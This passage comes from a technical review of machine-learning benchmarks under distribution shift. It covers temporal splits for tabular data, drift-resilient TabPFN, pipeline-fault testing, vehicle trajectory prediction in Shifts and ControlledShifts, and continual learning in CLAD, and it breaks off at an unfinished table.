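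For loan defaults, the error fell as the shift grew. Rubachev and colleagues explain that outcomes can become less noisy, which lowers every model's error. They argue that the shift still does harm, because a model trained on data from the later period would have done even better. A company that watches only its deployed model's error would not notice this loss.

### Which past data to train on

A drawback of TabReD's chronological split is that models never train on the newest data before the test period, which are used only to choose between models. If a company has records from January to August and will use the model in September and October, this scheme trains on January to June and validates on July and August.

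In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) measured two effects of this gap on three neural models. First, they kept the validation and test periods fixed and moved the training period up to the start of the test period, which improved scores by 1.62% on average and by 2.19% for a retrieval model called ModernNCA. Then they kept the training and test periods fixed and changed the validation period. Scores were 0.59% better when the validation data were about as far from the training data as the test data were. Validation data from right after the training period resemble the training data too closely, and lead to choosing models that do worse later.

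They recommend training on the newest data and validating on the oldest. In the example, the company would train on March to August and validate on January and February. The training data then sits directly between the validation and test periods. Training on recent data improved performance by more than the 0.91% lost by validating on earlier rather than later data. The scheme relies on drift being about as strong in both directions, which doesn't hold for every dataset.

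Across eleven models, the recommended scheme improved scores by 2.18% over TabReD's. Dividing the earlier data at random into training and validation sets improved them by 2.17%, but it raised the standard deviation between runs by 154%, compared with 17% for the recommended scheme. The test data still came from a later period in every comparison, so the success of the random division doesn't contradict the case against random splits.

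The training lag is also part of the reason retrieval models performed poorly. Under the recommended scheme, ModernNCA ranked around the middle of the eleven models, though TabR stayed near the bottom.

*Beyond IID* reports that, on data split by date or by group, validation sets that followed that structure gave better test results on average than random ones, although the ranking of models stayed the same. This seems to favour validation by date, but it is also compatible with Cai and Ye's advice to train on recent data. The paper's method divides the training data into intervals, uses each once as the validation set, and averages the resulting models, so most of those models trained on the newest interval.

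Cai and Ye also gave the models the date, encoded as daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles plus a trend. This improved the plain network by 1.31% and ModernNCA by 0.30%. Entering the date as an ordinary number made all three models they tried slightly worse.

### A model that expects drift

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, tried to build a model that predicts how the data will keep changing. They started from TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. It takes a whole training table as input and predicts the answers for new rows in one pass, without further training. A random causal model generates each artificial table by computing every variable from a few others plus noise, and the strength of each link between variables is a number.

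In the drift-resilient version, a second random model takes the date as input and changes some of those numbers. In one artificial table, for example, the link between income and default might weaken from year to year. After training on about 30 million such tables, the network has learned to detect changes within the training periods and extend them into the future.

Helli and colleagues tested it on 18 small datasets, eight of them artificial:

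| Score on later periods | Strongest competitor | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, artificial data | 66.5% | 75.4% |
| Accuracy, real data | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| ROC-AUC, artificial data | 74.9% | 84.4% |
| ROC-AUC, real data | 82.0% | 82.2% |

Most of the gain came from the artificial datasets. Helli and colleagues say that shifts in these datasets are stronger, while real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate. On real data, the gain in ROC-AUC was well within the margin of error, so the model hardly improved at ranking cases by risk. But its predicted probabilities were more reliable. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 6.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the best competitor.

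The computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so the method does not scale to tables as large as TabReD's. Newer models of this type can handle more data, but *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine and found that all of them lost performance under shift. *Beyond IID* found that such models struggled on data split by date mainly because those datasets are large. After controlling for dataset size, it found that the split by date made no significant difference to how they ranked against older methods.

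### When the pipeline breaks

For the four Yandex datasets, TabReD provides the finished features but not the proprietary feature code and internal logs behind them. If one of these features changes over time, researchers cannot tell whether conditions changed or the software that computes the feature did. The difference matters in a working system because a change in the population may call for retraining, while a broken pipeline needs repair.

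*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. One week the recorded listening time drops. If people are listening less, more of them will probably cancel. But if the software failed to match users to their listening records and filled in zeros, their risk of cancelling is unchanged and the model's inputs are wrong. The company won't know who cancelled until weeks later, so it can't measure the model's accuracy right away.

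Existing methods estimate accuracy without new labels by assuming one cause. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed, and gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the current ones. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes that only the recorded features changed, and matches current cases to old ones while keeping the old labels. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each estimate of the model's F1 score was from the truth:

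| Error in the estimated F1 score | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption holds and does worse than assuming no change when it doesn't.

Their own method reproduces both changes on old data with known answers. The engineers use pipeline records to identify what broke, for example that matching failed for half of the users, and cause the same failure in half of the old cases. They then reweight the old cases to resemble the current population, using only features that the fault did not affect, run the model on the altered cases, and score it against the known answers. To estimate the value of a repair, they repeat the test with that fault removed.

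Suppose new customers account for 20% of the old cases but 50% of current ones. Each old case from a new customer gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each of the others gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. With the fault, the model is right for 70% of new customers and 90% of the others, so its estimated current accuracy is 80%. If a repair would raise those figures to 80% and 92%, accuracy would rise to 86%, a gain of 6 points. With the old mix of customers, the estimated gain would be only 3.6 points.

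Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets with controlled changes of population and three ordered by date. They added simulated faults such as missing values, stale data and changed units. The method usually gave the best estimates of current performance. When values were missing in the subscriber data, its estimate of accuracy was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. But for the F1 score on loan defaults, assuming no change was slightly better. Reweighting the population improved estimates of the value of repairs for every combination of dataset group, fault type and measure.

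The main experiments assume that engineers have already identified every fault. In another test with four faults at once, the estimates got worse as more faults went unidentified.

A simulated 12-week run of the subscriber model shows how the estimates could guide repairs. In week 6, user-profile matching failed for many customers, but fixing it would have helped little, while correcting a faulty payment category would have helped most. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that occurred even without the simulated faults. The cancellation rate nearly doubled at the same time, but Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause of the fall. If similar customers had become more likely to cancel, reweighting old cases could not have reproduced the change, and the labels that would reveal it took 37 days to arrive.

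## Predicting the paths of other vehicles: Shifts and ControlledShifts

A self-driving car needs time to brake or change lanes smoothly, so its software must predict where nearby vehicles will be several seconds later. The software can check each prediction within seconds, but by then the car has already acted on it. Driving in a new city is expensive, so companies concentrate their fleets in a few places, and distribution shift occurs whenever a fleet expands to a new area.

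The vehicle task in Shifts tests such predictors on recordings from cities absent from the training data. ControlledShifts instead rearranges one existing collection so that all the unusual scenes are in the test set. The later discussion of ContinualDrive covers planners, which choose the car's own path.

### From tracks and a map to a path

Each scene in Shifts lasts ten seconds. The model receives the positions and speeds of vehicles and pedestrians from the first five seconds, recorded five times a second, and a detailed map with lanes, speed limits, crossings and traffic lights. It then predicts 25 positions for each vehicle of interest, covering the next five seconds.

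The model receives tracks that the car's perception software has already computed from sensor readings, rather than camera images. Yandex also removed scenes in which an onboard system failed or the tracks were physically impossible. The test therefore covers changes in how people drive in snow but largely excludes cases where snow blocks a sensor.

A vehicle at a junction could turn either way, so the model may offer up to five guesses at its path. Each guess has a confidence, and the confidences add up to 1.

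### ADE, FDE and the best of several guesses

Let d(t) be the distance between the predicted and true positions at moment t, out of T moments. The average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

ADE = [d(1) + … + d(T)] / T

FDE = d(T)

Suppose a car at a T-junction turns left, and a model makes two guesses, scored at three moments instead of 25:

| Guess | Distances from the true path (m) | ADE | FDE |
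|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Right turn | 1, 5, 12 | 6 | 12 |

The usual scores, minADE and minFDE, use only the best guess, so here they are 1 and 1.5 metres. Taking the minimum rewards varied guesses. If 60% of cars turn left and 40% turn right, a model that guesses left twice has an expected minADE of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 metres, assuming the distances are the same when the car turns right. A model that guesses one turn each way always has a minADE of 1 metre.

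The minimum also doesn't account for confidence, so a model gets full credit for a correct guess even if it gave that guess a 1% chance. A car has to act before it is known which guess was best. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) tested several pedestrian predictors on recordings from a real autonomous vehicle. When limited to a single guess, none beat the assumption that people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction.

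Weighted ADE averages the ADE of all the guesses, weighted by their confidences. It has the opposite fault, because it discourages a model from predicting two possible paths for a vehicle. Malinin and colleagues show that a model can always minimise its expected weighted ADE by predicting just one path. They warn that it might predict that a vehicle will drive straight on at a T-junction, although their numerical example uses squared distances. With plain distances and two possible turns, the best single path is the more likely turn.

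They therefore introduce the corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL), which measures how improbable the true path was according to the model. It places a bell curve with a spread of one metre around every predicted position. If c is a guess's confidence and S is the sum of its squared distances from the true path, then

cNLL = −ln [c₁ × e^(−S₁/2) + c₂ × e^(−S₂/2) + …]

A perfect, fully confident prediction scores zero. In the junction example, cNLL favours the model that predicts both turns with the right confidences:

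| Model | Expected minADE | Expected weighted ADE | Expected cNLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn only | 3.0 | 3.0 | 35 |
| Left turn 60%, right turn 40% | 1.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Because the distances are squared, a few large misses can dominate cNLL. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* that the fixed one-metre spread prevents a model from representing uncertainty about a path by widening the curve around it.

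### From dry Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

Yandex's fleet recorded the 600,000 scenes in Shifts over eight months. They add up to 1,667 hours, more than any earlier public dataset for this task. The canonical partition uses about three quarters of them:

| Part | Scenes | Places | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 388,406 | Moscow | Dry |
| In-domain development | 27,036 | Moscow | Dry |
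| In-domain evaluation | 26,865 | Moscow | Dry |
| Shifted development | 9,569 | Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | Dry or wet |
| Shifted evaluation | 9,939 | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | Dry or wet |

Yandex Research's competition page, *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, lists Innopolis instead of Tel Aviv in the evaluation data. The scene counts support the partition above, since the 6,617 scenes from Ann Arbor and 3,322 from Tel Aviv add up to 9,939.

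The shift is mostly a change of city. The partition leaves out wet scenes from Moscow, so the shifted evaluation set contains at most 2,057 wet scenes. At least 79% of the set is therefore dry, and a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model performs in rain or snow.

For baselines, Malinin and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network to imitate recorded paths, called behavioural cloning (BC) and the deep imitative model (DIM). They used each kind alone and in ensembles. Every member of an ensemble proposes ten paths, all the members score every path by how probable they find it, and the ensemble keeps the five with the best average score. All the models did worse in the new cities:

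| Evaluation data, in-domain → shifted | minADE (m) | Weighted ADE (m) | cNLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single BC | 0.83 → 1.08 | 1.10 → 1.41 | 60.2 → 98.8 |
| Five BC models | 0.78 → 1.01 | 1.03 → 1.30 | 57.8 → 95.0 |
| Single DIM | 0.76 → 0.94 | 1.55 → 1.88 | 50.5 → 76.0 |
| Five DIM models | 0.73 → 0.92 | 1.42 → 1.75 | 51.2 → 78.9 |

DIM scores better on minADE, while BC scores better on weighted ADE. Malinin and colleagues suggest that DIM's predictions are more widely spread. That makes DIM more likely to have one good prediction at a junction, but also leads it to predict needlessly complicated paths when a car is obviously going straight.

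A developer who tested only on the shifted development scenes, from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin, would have underestimated the increase in error on the evaluation scenes. The single BC model's minADE was 17% higher on those development scenes than on the in-domain ones, but 31% higher on the evaluation scenes.

The errors in metres are also a poor guide to ordinary driving. Yandex favoured scenes in which its own predictor had made mistakes, which raises the average error. But vehicles tagged as stationary are almost as common in the data as those tagged as moving forward, which lowers the average because a parked car is easy to predict.

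### A missing control

Traffic in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor may also be harder for any model to predict. Koh and colleagues ran this kind of control for wheat images and tumour slides, but Malinin and colleagues do not train a model on the two cities to check. They have the data to do so, since the full training data include 24,625 scenes from these cities, all unused in the canonical partition.

*CityGen* (2026) includes a control of this kind for nuScenes, a driving dataset from Singapore and Boston. It tests models on Boston data after training them only on Singapore data, and compares them with a reference model trained on both cities. The reference model may have trained on its own test scenes, because it trains on the full dataset and the test uses all the Boston scenes. This would exaggerate the effect of the shift.

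### Uncertainty that ranks errors but misses the new city

The ensemble's uncertainty about a vehicle is high when the ensemble's members assign low probability to even their five best paths. On the evaluation data, this uncertainty barely distinguished the new cities from Moscow. The ROC-AUC was between 51% and 53% for the models in the table, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Malinin and colleagues think the reason may be that data uncertainty is high everywhere. A driver approaching a fork could take either branch, whether in Moscow or Ann Arbor, so the model's predictions are often uncertain in both cities, and the extra uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar city is hard to detect.

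The same uncertainty scores were much better at finding bad predictions. Over the whole evaluation set, the ensemble of five BC models had an R-AUC (the area under the retention curve) of 10.6. Uninformative scores would have given about 32.6, half the ensemble's mean cNLL of 65.2. The scores also ranked predictions well in the new cities, where the R-AUC was 16.9, compared with about 47.5 for uninformative scores. A car could therefore use these scores to flag predictions that are likely to be bad, but not to detect that it had left the conditions it was trained for.

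### The winning entry

The competition ranked entries by R-AUC calculated from cNLL. SBteam, from the robotics laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, won. *Transformer based trajectory prediction* (Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer, 2021) describes the team's method. The method draws the map and traffic as an image with many layers, which a Transformer converts into five paths with confidences. Another output is trained to predict the size of the model's error and serves as the uncertainty score.

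| Entry | R-AUC (cNLL) | cNLL | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBteam | 2.57 | 15.67 | 0.53 | 1.01 |
| Alexey and Dmitry | 2.62 | 15.59 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| HOME (unranked) | 3.45 | 24.63 | 0.54 | 1.07 |
| NTU CMLab Mira | 8.63 | 61.86 | 0.80 | 1.72 |
| Organisers' five BC models | 10.57 | 65.20 | 0.82 | 1.77 |

SBteam won because its uncertainty estimates ranked its errors slightly better than the runner-up's did, although the runner-up predicted paths slightly more accurately. Compared with the organisers' baseline, nearly all of SBteam's gain came from more accurate paths. R-AUC was about 16% of the mean cNLL for both SBteam and the baseline, so relative to the size of its errors, SBteam's uncertainty estimates were no more informative than the baseline's.

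The ranking depended heavily on the metric. Yandex Research originally planned to rank entries by R-AUC based on weighted ADE. On that measure the organisers' BC ensemble scored 0.258, better than the runner-up's 0.327 and the winner's 0.455. The teams would presumably have trained different models for that metric, since SBteam trained its path predictions on essentially the same formula as cNLL.

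### Later attempts to detect the shift

Wiederer and colleagues adapted a stronger predictor, HiVT, which represents lanes and vehicles as sets of connected points instead of as an image. Its minADE was 20% higher in the new cities (0.47 metres) than in Moscow (0.39 metres), though even the higher error was well below that of any baseline in Moscow.

They then gave the model two separate uncertainty scores. One measures how close a scene's internal representation is to those of the training scenes, and the other predicts the size of the error, as SBteam's score does. The table compares them with the earlier scores. The further a score's R-AUC is below the uninformative level, the more informative the score is about errors.

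| Uncertainty score | Detecting new cities (ROC-AUC) | R-AUC (weighted ADE) | Uninformative R-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five BC models, path probabilities | 52.1% | 0.258 | 0.54 |
| SBteam, predicted error | 53.1% | 0.455 | 0.93 |
| HiVT, distance from training scenes | 56.8% | 0.440 | 0.54 |
| HiVT, predicted error | 52.3% | 0.232 | 0.54 |

Predicted error was far better for ranking, and distance from the training scenes was somewhat better for detecting the new cities. Ranking and detection also called for different scores on the weather task.

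De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, raised detection to 71.0%. Their method takes the last five seconds, which the car has already observed, and trains an additional network to predict the second half from the first. During use, it calculates how strongly the network's last hidden layer would have to change to reduce the prediction error. A large value suggests an unfamiliar scene. The error itself was barely better than chance at detecting such scenes, with a ROC-AUC of 51.0%.

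At 71%, a randomly chosen scene from the new cities still looks more familiar than a randomly chosen Moscow scene 29% of the time, so an alarm based on one scene would often be wrong. The direction of the signal is also unreliable, since unfamiliar manoeuvres in Argoverse, another driving dataset, often produced smaller values than familiar ones. De Vita and colleagues attribute this reversal to unstable training, but a developer who did not know about it in advance would mistake unfamiliar manoeuvres for familiar ones. They also do not test on Shifts whether their score identifies large errors, which matters more for driving than identifying the city.

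### ControlledShifts: one collection, three splits

Navarro and colleagues released ControlledShifts in August 2026 because researchers had been testing robustness to different shifts in incompatible ways. They use about 45,000 scenarios from the Open Motion Dataset recorded by Waymo, an American self-driving company. They build each benchmark from two functions. A characterization function describes every scenario, for example by counting something in it. A splitting function uses these descriptions to divide the scenarios into those that models may train on ("seen") and those that are only for testing ("unseen"). Developers can replace either function to create a new benchmark. About 70% of the scenarios are for training, 15% for in-domain validation and 15% for the shifted test.

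BackgroundAgents concerns road users that do not affect the ego vehicle, the one at the centre of the scenario. In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues had human annotators label the road users that do affect it. The characterization function counts the remaining road users in each scenario, and the splitting function holds out the 15% of scenarios with the highest counts.

Navarro and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of the held-out scenarios. They first write that they delete the irrelevant road users, since doing so should not change a good predictor's output. In their appendix, they describe the test scenarios as densely populated with irrelevant road users. The collision results below fit the first description better.

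EgoSafeShift holds out the 15% of scenarios with the highest safety-relevance scores. It adapts a method by Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), who estimated what would have happened if road users had not acted to avoid trouble, so a scenario can score high even if everybody drove well and nothing went wrong. EgoSafeShift's version scores each scenario from the ego vehicle's viewpoint.

Environments holds out unusual road layouts. The characterization function turns each map into a network of connected points and summarises its shape by calculating how heat would spread through it. The splitting function groups similar maps into clusters and holds out the most distinct clusters. The held-out maps mainly show long, straight roads with few crossings and are simpler than the training maps.

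The three test sets have little in common. Any two of them share between 1% and 9% of their combined scenarios.

### What the models lost

Navarro and colleagues tested four Transformer-based predictors and the naive one described earlier, which knows only the ego vehicle's own past movement. Each model makes six guesses. As a comparison, they also split the scenarios at random. The table shows how much minFDE rose from seen to unseen scenarios:

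| Change in minFDE | Random split | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |
| AutoBot | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |
| Average change in collision rate | −0.2% | −21.9% | +25.6% | −5.4% |

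A collision here means that a predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's recorded path. EgoSafeShift was the only one of the three shifts to raise the collision rate, but a developer who looked only at distances would rank it as the mildest because it had the smallest average effect on final position.

The naive predictor has no information about other road users, so neither a crowd of irrelevant ones nor their deletion can affect it directly. Its error still rose by 12% in BackgroundAgents, so the ego vehicles in the held-out scenarios must also have moved less predictably. This probably explains part of the 21% to 27% increase in error for the other models.

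For Environments, by contrast, the naive predictor's final error fell, which suggests that the held-out roads were somewhat easier. Yet every model that used the map did worse on them. This is the best evidence in ControlledShifts that unfamiliarity itself caused errors.

AutoBot's large losses need caution because something may have gone wrong in its training. If so, its results are weak evidence about the design. One of the reported metrics adds (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the confidence in the best guess. For AutoBot this addition is always about 0.694, or (5/6)², the value that results from giving all six guesses the same confidence. Its average error was also about as large as its final error, although errors normally grow as a prediction reaches further ahead.

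### Quality and stability

A percentage increase can make a weak model look robust, so Navarro and colleagues give each model two scores. Both start from a ratio of errors:

ratio = reference error / model's error

For quality, the reference is the naive predictor on the same benchmark. For stability, it is the model's own error with the random split. A ratio above 1 means that the model did better than the reference. For each metric they combine the seen and unseen ratios as

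√(seen ratio × unseen ratio)

and then average the results over five metrics and the three benchmarks.

In BackgroundAgents, for example, the naive predictor's minFDE on unseen scenarios was 12.758 metres and Wayformer's was 2.944 metres, so the quality ratio is 12.758 / 2.944 = 4.33. On seen scenarios it is 11.364 / 2.426 = 4.68, and the two combine to 4.51. With the random split, Wayformer's error on unseen scenarios was 2.327 metres, so the stability ratio is 2.327 / 2.944 = 0.79.

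Averaging the published scores for the three benchmarks gives:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive predictor has the lowest quality and the highest stability, so neither score is enough alone. A high stability score can also hide losses on individual metrics. MTR scored 0.99 for stability on BackgroundAgents even though its final error rose by 21%, because its collision rate fell by 39% and offset the losses on the other metrics. Without collisions, its stability would be 0.93. If the test scenarios contain fewer road users to hit, the fall in collisions does not show that the model predicted better.

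Including the seen scenarios causes a similar problem. Wayformer's stability on EgoSafeShift was 1.03, so it apparently did better with the shift than without it. Removing the most safety-relevant scenarios had made the seen set easier, which raised the score.

### Do all the differences come from the shift?

Navarro and colleagues conclude that all the reported differences are due to the shift, but this does not follow, because they trained each model only once per benchmark. Training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different models. With a single run, this variation remains in the results and cannot be measured.

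The random split measures only part of the noise. It compares one trained model's results on two similar sets of scenarios, so the changes of up to 1.3% in minFDE reflect which scenarios fell in each set, not how much a second training run would differ.

*TrajFlow* (2023) gives a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. It reports results for three predictors on nuScenes, each trained five times. The spread in minFDE was about 2% of the error for Trajectron++, the most accurate, and about 6% for the other two. Variation can be larger on shifted data, as with the WILDS tumour slides.

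A 21% increase in final error, found in four models, is very unlikely to be due to chance variation in training. The difference between Wayformer's 8.0% and MTR's 7.6% on Environments is not meaningful without repeated runs. Stability is especially sensitive to variation between runs because it divides the error of one training run by that of another. If each run varies by 2%, their ratio varies by about 3%, so the order of MTR, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, which are only four points apart, could easily change.

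Some papers are more careful. *STEP* (2025), a platform for testing predictors, trains the same model several times and rotates the test set through nine parts of the data. *MOVER* (2026), which describes a planner, reports results from single runs in one experiment but warns against interpreting differences of a few millimetres between separately trained models.

More runs would still not show whether unfamiliarity or difficulty causes the errors. The models trained on the random split have seen many of the unusual scenarios, so Navarro and colleagues could test them on unusual scenarios left out of their training. If those models made equally large errors, the cause would be difficulty.

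### Collected or re-split data?

A new city changes the roads, the traffic and drivers' habits all at once. A company that expands faces the same combined change, so Shifts gives the more realistic estimate of the total increase in error, at least for a fleet moving from Moscow to these two cities. It is much less helpful for deciding what to fix, because the increase could come from unfamiliar junctions or from different driving styles, which call for different training data.

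ControlledShifts is better for diagnosis, because all its scenarios come from one source and its developers can add a new shift without collecting new driving data. But the naive predictor's results show that holding out one property does not keep the others constant, and every re-split is limited to what Waymo recorded. Navarro and colleagues also note that trajectory datasets often lack labels for weather and time of day.

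Researchers can study shifts beyond one company's data by training on one dataset and testing on another. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) does this with 24 datasets from cars, drones and fixed cameras, and examines whether a measure of distance between datasets predicts how well a model will transfer. The datasets differ in format as well as traffic, so the comparison is limited to what they share. It scores only the first three seconds of each prediction because some datasets don't extend beyond that.

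The Shifts data could also support a controlled test of weather, since every scene has labels for place and precipitation. The canonical partition leaves out about 69,000 wet scenes from Moscow. Testing the existing models on some of them would change the weather while keeping the city the same. Training another model on the rest would show how much of any increase in error was due to the models' unfamiliarity with wet weather, and how much to vehicles' paths being harder to predict on wet roads.

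## CLAD: recognising road users as conditions change

CLAD tests models that keep learning after their initial training, whereas the benchmarks covered so far mostly test models that stay fixed. Verwimp, Yang and colleagues (2022) built it at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Chinese company Huawei. They start from a common problem. When engineers find that a car's software misses tricycles or fails in snow, they collect new images and retrain the model from scratch, which takes a lot of time and energy. Training on the new images alone takes less of both, but the model may forget what it learned from the old ones.

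### How researchers were testing continual learning

Verwimp and colleagues first searched the 2021 proceedings of three leading conferences and found 60 papers on continual learning, containing 188 classification experiments. In 90% of the experiments, researchers divided the classes of an ordinary dataset into artificial tasks. A model might learn to recognise aeroplanes and cars, then deer and cats, without seeing the earlier classes again. Another 8.5% kept the same classes and changed only how they looked, for example by rotating handwritten digits. Only 1.5%, or about three experiments, used more gradual changes.

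On a road, classes seldom vanish for good. Pedestrians become rare on a highway or late at night and return in the morning. Whether the set of classes changes affects how much a model forgets. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found less forgetting when only the appearance of the images changed, and attributes this to the fixed set of classes, which keeps a model from confusing old classes with new ones. A method that does well on artificial tasks may therefore be solving a problem that rarely arises in driving.

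### CLAD-C: three days and three nights in order

CLAD uses only the labelled images from SODA10M, a collection of 10 million unlabelled and 20,000 labelled road images from China. Han, Liang and colleagues report in *SODA10M* that taxi drivers recorded the images with phones or dashboard cameras, one every ten seconds.

For CLAD-C, the classification test, Verwimp and colleagues cut single objects out of these images and removed any that were very small or partly hidden. The model has to assign each object to one of six classes. It sees 22,249 training objects once each, in the order of recording, over three days and three nights in November 2019. *ICCV SSLAD Workshop Competition* (2021), a set of slides from the team that later won the CLAD-C competition, breaks them down as follows:

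| Period | Cars | Trucks | Trams and buses | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Tricycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 2,498 | 1,324 | 157 | 300 | 821 | 57 |
| Night 1 | 721 | 400 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 2 | 3,066 | 2,051 | 190 | 972 | 442 | 21 |
| Night 2 | 1,722 | 744 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day 3 | 2,939 | 895 | 367 | 259 | 55 | 2 |
| Night 3 | 1,235 | 77 | 103 | 303 | 397 | 1 |

Verwimp and colleagues give somewhat different class totals, including 221 tricycles, but cars dominate in both counts.

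Light and traffic change together in this stream. If a model gets worse at recognising pedestrians after the first night, the cause could be the dark images or the absence of pedestrians, and CLAD-C provides no way to tell which. The totals also count some objects more than once, because the same truck can appear in several images in a row.

### Average mean class accuracy

CLAD-C uses a score called average mean class accuracy (AMCA). Let A(t, c) be the model's accuracy on class c at test t, with T tests and C classes. Then

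AMCA = [sum of A(t, c) over all tests and classes] / (T × C)

Each class has the same weight, however rare it is. In an early trial by the Bologna team, a model ended the stream with these accuracies: cars 96%, pedestrians 78%, cyclists 71%, trams 64%, trucks 47% and tricycles 0%. Their plain average is 59%. Weighting the classes by their number of objects in the validation set would give about 75%, which would largely hide the model's failure to recognise any tricycles.

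Equal weighting also makes the score depend heavily on very few objects. The test set has 24,818 cars and 174 tricycles, so one tricycle counts as much as 143 cars. A difference of about a point between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better, especially since some of the 174 may be the same tricycle photographed twice.

CLAD tests the model six times, at the end of each day and each night. A single test at the end would not show that a model had stopped recognising a class overnight and relearned it the next day, although a car using that model would have been unsafe in between. Verwimp and colleagues would prefer to test continuously and measure the area under the accuracy curve, but this takes too much computation.

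Each test uses the whole test set, including conditions that the model has not yet been trained on. Night scenes supply 62% of the test pedestrians, but the training data contains no pedestrians at night until the last period. A low pedestrian score in the first five tests may therefore reflect this missing training data as well as forgetting.

The test dates are another problem. TabReD trains on earlier data and tests on later data, but every CLAD-C test object dates from the first training day, 11 November 2019, or earlier. The score measures how well a model handles day and night in general, not whether updating it on one day's images helps on the next day.

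### Replay and the winning entry

Verwimp and colleagues ran CLAD as a competition at SSLAD, a 2021 workshop at the computer-vision conference ICCV. Forty-nine teams took part in the CLAD-C track. A model could store at most 1,000 objects and process at most ten new ones at a time. It could have at most 105% as many parameters as ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 25 million, and could be pretrained only on ImageNet. It also had to be ready for testing at any moment, which ruled out retraining from the stored objects just before a test.

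| Method | AMCA |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.8 |
| Balanced replay | 53.5 |
| Third place | 64.5 |
| Second place | 65.5 |
| First place | 68.6 |

Plain fine-tuning trains on each batch as it arrives, and its accuracy on each class rises and falls with how often that class has appeared recently. Balanced replay divides the 1,000 stored objects equally among the classes. With batches of ten, it adds enough stored objects for every class to have at least 20/6, or about 3.3, objects per training step. The model therefore continues to train on pedestrians on nights when the stream contains none.

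The winners, Graffieti, Borghi and colleagues (*Report of Choco Leibniz Team*, 2021), stored only 100 objects per class and drew half of each batch from this memory. A larger memory did not help, probably because the stream has only about 80 tricycles, so the extra space would have gone to more common classes. The team also kept a separate copy of the final layer's weights and merged it with the new weights after each period, to protect classes missing from that period.

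One of their most important steps, unrelated to continual learning, was to enlarge each crop to 224 × 224 pixels, from 64 × 64 by their account (Verwimp and colleagues give 32 × 32). This adds no information, but it matches the image size used in the network's pretraining. Graffieti and colleagues rated this step as highly as replay, and rated merging weights lower. The second-placed team got worse results when it tried the same merging technique. The baselines did not use the winner's settings, so the winner's 15-point lead over balanced replay does not measure how much better its continual-learning method is.

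### Learning without stored images

Stored images take up space and may raise privacy concerns, so some later methods keep none. *Prototype-Sample Relation Distillation* (2023) tested three of these on CLAD-C. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier data, scored 62.5. Learning without forgetting (LwF), which keeps the model's outputs close to those of its earlier version, scored 63.7. The new method, which preserves how similar each image is to a typical example of each class, scored 65.1. Plain fine-tuning scored 40.5. These scores are not comparable with the 2021 competition entries, because the experiment used batches of 32 and the competition allowed ten.

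Zhuang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Analytic Exemplar-Free Continual Learning with Large Models for Imbalanced Autonomous Driving*, avoid forgetting by calculating the classifier directly. A frozen pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a simple linear classifier learns to map them to classes. With a single feature x and an answer y, the classifier's weight is

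w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x² + γ)

where γ is a small constant that keeps the weight from becoming too large. Suppose the daytime images give sums of 6 and 9, the night images add 2 and 6, and γ is 1. Then w = 8 / 16 = 0.5, exactly as if the model had trained on both sets at once. The program stores the running totals, so it can discard the images. Zhuang and colleagues prove the same result for many features.

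A classifier that cannot forget can still perform poorly on rare classes, so the program also tracks the mean and spread of each class's features. It uses these to draw artificial examples from a bell curve until every class is as large as the largest. There are about 12,000 more cars than tricycles, so nearly all the tricycles used to balance the classifier are artificial, and all of the artificial ones are based on about 80 real ones.

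| Method, all with the same pretrained network | Stored images | AMCA |
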